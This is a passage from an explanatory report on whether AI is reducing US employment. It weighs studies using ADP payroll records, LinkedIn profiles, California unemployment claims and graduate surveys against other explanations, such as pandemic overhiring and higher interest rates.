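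Goldman compares industries and finds that those where more companies have adopted AI have higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker job growth. The affected occupations include marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the rate for all technology workers, though young people also tend to be hurt first in an ordinary hiring slowdown. In an August report, Goldman called the effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). By late October, a Goldman memo also described effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

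Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The average of about 5,000 a month is less than half of its modelled loss of 11,000 a month. But employers named AI far more often in 2026. In the first half of that year, Challenger recorded about 17,000 AI-attributed cuts a month, more than Goldman's modelled loss, so the lower average may not mean that most of the effect comes from reduced hiring. Announced cuts also do not measure how many jobs were actually lost to AI.

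Spending on AI has also created jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. These jobs can hide losses elsewhere when only the national total is considered, but they rarely go to the people who lost office jobs, and they end when the buildings are finished.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed US evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 million and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of companies from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by AI exposure and divides them into five groups.

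Total employment at these companies grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations, which is at most a mild slowdown. The difference was much larger for workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three.

The study's main result is a 19% shortfall in young workers in exposed jobs. For every 100 of these workers in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, but there would have been 110 if their numbers had grown as fast as those in less exposed jobs. About half of the shortfall therefore comes from growth in less exposed jobs, and the rest from the decline in exposed ones. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

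The 2025 version of the study found that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025. This is an actual fall in employment, so it is not comparable with the 19% shortfall. The researchers have also since changed how they match job titles to occupations.

The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because of layoffs. Young workers became less likely to leave their employers, voluntarily or not, and that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in jobs with little exposure.

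Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable shortfall among experienced workers, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two groups most exposed to AI grew by about 10%. Their study therefore does little to explain Amazon's layoffs, which affected mid-level software engineers more than other engineers. AI could still have replaced some experienced engineers at a few large companies without the study detecting it, because a loss of several thousand jobs would barely change an average across so many employers.

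The researchers also used Anthropic's data on Claude use to separate occupations where people mostly have Claude do a task from those where they mostly use it as an aid. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but did not fall in the same way in the second. This is some of the best evidence that AI contributed to the decline, although occupations with easily automated tasks may differ in other ways too.

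Large companies and people in occupations exposed to AI make up a larger share of ADP's sample than of the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The margin of error for the survey's estimate included zero.

The ADP data and the government survey agree much more closely on the industries most relevant to technology layoffs. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. The two sources differ mainly on education, health and public administration, and changes in how the government weights its survey may explain part of the difference. The ADP result is therefore more reliable for office jobs in professional, information and financial services than for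 the economy as a whole.

### Companies that adopt AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million people at more than 280,000 US companies to examine whether the companies that hired fewer young people were the ones using AI, which a study of occupations cannot show. It counts companies as adopters if they have advertised for someone to build generative AI into their operations. By March 2025, 10,433 companies had done so, making up 3.7% of the companies but about 16% of the jobs.

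According to the May 2026 version of the paper, junior employment at companies that adopted AI began to fall relative to other companies in early 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment continued on its earlier path. The decline in junior employment again came mainly from reduced hiring, and junior staff at the adopting companies became less likely to leave.

A company that first advertised an AI job in 2025 counts as an adopter in 2023, when it may have used very little AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore also measure changes from the date of each company's first advertisement. Adopters and other companies followed similar paths for the two years before that date. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after it and was 8% lower after two years. This is stronger evidence, although a company may start using AI well before or after it advertises for a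 specialist.

Companies may have cut junior hiring without AI having taken over the work. The cuts began soon after ChatGPT's release, and automation normally takes longer to affect employment. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers hired fewer people because they expected AI to take over junior tasks, but they cannot test this with their data. If managers expected too much of AI, companies may later have to resume hiring.

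The study's estimate could also be too low or too high. Employees often use AI without any formal project, so some companies in the comparison group were using it too, which would make the measured effect too small. But people whom adopters did not hire may have found jobs at other companies, in which case the 9% would overstate the loss to the economy.

Evidence from Denmark gives less support to the idea that companies adopting AI cut jobs. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 paper by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked a survey of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records. It found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Their later work finds that early-career employment has fallen in Denmark too, but that companies adopting AI have mostly reorganised tasks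 instead of reducing staff.

If young workers' job prospects worsen even where employers that adopt AI are not cutting jobs, something other than AI may be responsible. But the Danish surveys covered many occupations outside technology and took place in 2023 and 2024, when workers mostly had chatbots rather than agents that could complete long programming tasks. The results are good evidence against a large early effect across the occupations surveyed, but they are weak evidence about American software companies in 2026.

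In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score each of these large American companies' adoption of AI from 1 to 5, based on what the company wrote about AI in its annual report. In 2025, 11% of companies had made AI a core part of their business, and another 10% were using it in production. Technology companies made up two-thirds of these adopters. Microsoft and Amazon have had the top score since 2023.

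Companies with higher scores did not have significantly higher revenue per employee, which should have risen if AI had let them do the same business with far fewer people. But this measure would not reveal a cut the size of Amazon's. The company's 30,000 office layoffs were only 1.9% of its workforce, so they would raise revenue per employee by about 2%, even if AI had replaced everyone laid off. That increase would be hard to distinguish from the effect of Amazon's revenue growth, which was about 12% a year at the time. Companies also score higher for putting AI into their products, whether or not it does any work their staff used to do.

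### How junior hiring can fall while total employment hardly changes

In the ADP data, fewer than 10% of employees are aged 22 to 25, and about 57% of that age group worked in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI in 2022. That is at most 57 of every 1,000 employees. An 11% fall in this group is about six people, while total employment at these companies grew by 60 for every 1,000.

Young people also moved between occupations or started in different ones. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline, so total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, but employment grew in every older age group.

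A company can reduce its junior staff quickly without dismissing anyone. Suppose it employs 100 junior developers, and 30% of them resign or are promoted each year. It normally hires 30 replacements. If it hires 24 instead, it will have 94 junior developers after one year and about 90 after two. A 20% cut in hiring would therefore reduce junior employment by about 10% in two years, which is close to what Hosseini and Lichtinger found at companies that adopted AI.

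If AI slowed graduate hiring, unemployment might not rise much, because some graduates would take other jobs or stay in education. Irwin and Brown (2026) similarly suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may slow hiring before it affects the unemployment rate.

### Did the decline begin before AI?

The main dispute is whether young workers in exposed jobs fell behind because of AI or because of other changes, such as the pandemic boom. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and colleagues, 2026) argues that the decline began before ChatGPT's release. Other economists have pointed to higher interest rates and remote work.

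Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the decline started before November 2022. Compared with the jobs least exposed to AI, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

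They argue that a correction should have stopped once exposed jobs returned to their earlier position. Instead, the gap kept widening for more than three years, even after interest rates started to fall. That is a good argument against a simple correction, but overhiring can have longer effects. Workers hired at 23 in 2021 were about 28 in 2026, and if too many of them stayed, their company may have needed fewer new graduates for several years.

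The researchers also compared occupations after allowing for other differences between them. The table shows how employment of people aged 22 to 25 changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Difference taken into account | Gap in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
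| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates predates 2020 and mostly reflects manufacturing and construction, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected software companies. In a separate test, Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that junior employment responded differently to unexpected changes in monetary policy at companies that adopted AI than at those that did not.

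Adjusting for education makes a much bigger difference, halving the gap and leaving a range that includes zero. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have harmed young graduates' prospects. Alternatively, AI may affect these jobs partly because it is good at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. The data cannot show which explanation is right, so plausible estimates run from about −18 points to −8.

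The overall gap stays about the same when the researchers exclude programmers and other computer occupations, and it shrinks only slightly when they exclude technology companies. This is good evidence against the claim that the whole pattern comes from overhiring in technology or from the tax rule on research costs. It does not show why employment fell among young software developers. AI could explain the fall among customer service staff while overhiring explains much of the fall among developers.

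The early part of the decline is especially hard to attribute to AI doing developers' work. AI systems solved only 4.4% of the problems in a software engineering benchmark in 2023, compared with 71.7% in 2024. Companies that reduced junior hiring in 2023 therefore did so because of what they expected AI to do, or for other reasons. AI replacing developers is a more plausible explanation for the widening since 2025, when the tools were much better and the pandemic was further in the past.

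Another weakness is in the comparisons within the same company, which help rule out problems that affect an employer's whole staff. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that these estimates still point in the same direction but now depend more on the choice of method. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* goes further, calling the evidence as a whole inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

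### Unemployment claims in California

Most of these studies measure employment or hiring. Claims for unemployment benefits track layoffs more closely, because people who resign usually do not qualify. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts California's claims by the AI exposure of each claimant's previous occupation.

They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed workers between ChatGPT's release and May 2026, and exposed workers' share of claims was not significantly higher than before the pandemic. But claims increased among exposed workers with college degrees and rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area. They were also particularly high in information and professional services, which include many technology companies. Claims in many of these groups were still above their pre-pandemic level in May 2026.

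This increase in unemployment claims is some of the clearest evidence that technology workers exposed to AI have lost jobs, as well as being hired less often. It is much weaker evidence that AI replaced them, because the increase began when technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic, and in the places where those companies are based. Overhiring is a less convincing explanation for why claims remained high in 2026, but by then companies were also cutting staff to protect profits from the cost of data centres.

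The researchers checked whether their method could detect layoffs that employers attribute to AI. For six large employers that had announced such layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025, they compared the dates in WARN notices with later benefit claims. About 58% of the affected employees claimed benefits within ten weeks, after an adjustment for normal turnover, according to TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker, finds no statewide layoff surge*. The check shows that the layoffs took place and that the tracker can detect them, but not whether AI was the reason for them.

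Thousands of layoffs could still go unnoticed in the statewide figures. In September 2026, the three-month average of claims from people in highly exposed occupations fell by about 2,300, to 49,900 a month. If 58% of laid-off workers file claims, about 4,000 additional layoffs a month for three months would raise the average by the same amount. About 12,000 people in exposed jobs could therefore be laid off in a quarter without changing the average by more than it changed in September.

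### Recent graduates

People who have never had a job do not appear in layoff figures and usually cannot claim unemployment benefits. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey, which includes people who have never worked. It covers June to August 2026 because graduates' unemployment is especially high in summer and AI use at work had spread by then.

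Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed, although this raised the rate by nearly two percentage points. Some of their results linked higher unemployment in 2026 to occupations suited to remote work.

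*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by subject and finds that employment soon after graduation fell by five percentage points among those whose degrees were most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

Both results can be right. If a fifth of graduates have highly exposed degrees, a five-point fall in their employment lowers the average for all graduates by only one point, which a household survey could easily miss. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop also counts as employed. The Census result is therefore more relevant to new programmers, while Fairlie and Wu's result is better evidence that graduates in general are not facing a sudden rise in unemployment.

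### What employers report

Surveys of employers also suggest that few had laid people off because of AI by early 2026. In September 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported that only about 1% of service companies in its region had done so in the previous six months, though 13% expected to in the next six. The survey covered many industries in and around New York, so it provides little information about a few very large layoffs in Seattle.

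Goldman Sachs surveyed its investment bankers in autumn 2025, and they estimated that 11% of their clients were cutting jobs because of AI. The figure may be higher than the New York Fed's because the bank's clients tend to be large companies and bankers hear about plans as well as completed layoffs. The estimate is also second-hand, and even if it is right, the number of jobs could be small. If the clients were all the same size and 11% of them cut 5% of their staff, total employment at the clients would fall by about 0.6%.

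*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports a survey of almost 6,000 finance chiefs, chief executives and other managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of companies reported that AI had had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the companies surveyed expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Because the technology sector employs only a small share of workers, its cuts could be much larger without changing this economy-wide average much.

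Goldman forecasts that AI could eventually displace one in 11 workers but doesn't expect the layoffs until a recession, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. Lichtenberg reports that the bank expects employers to keep hiring and dismissing few people for another year. If the bank is right, employment data up to December 2026 would understate how many existing jobs AI could already do. But sceptics of the forecast think managers keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output. If so, some of those jobs may survive a recession too.
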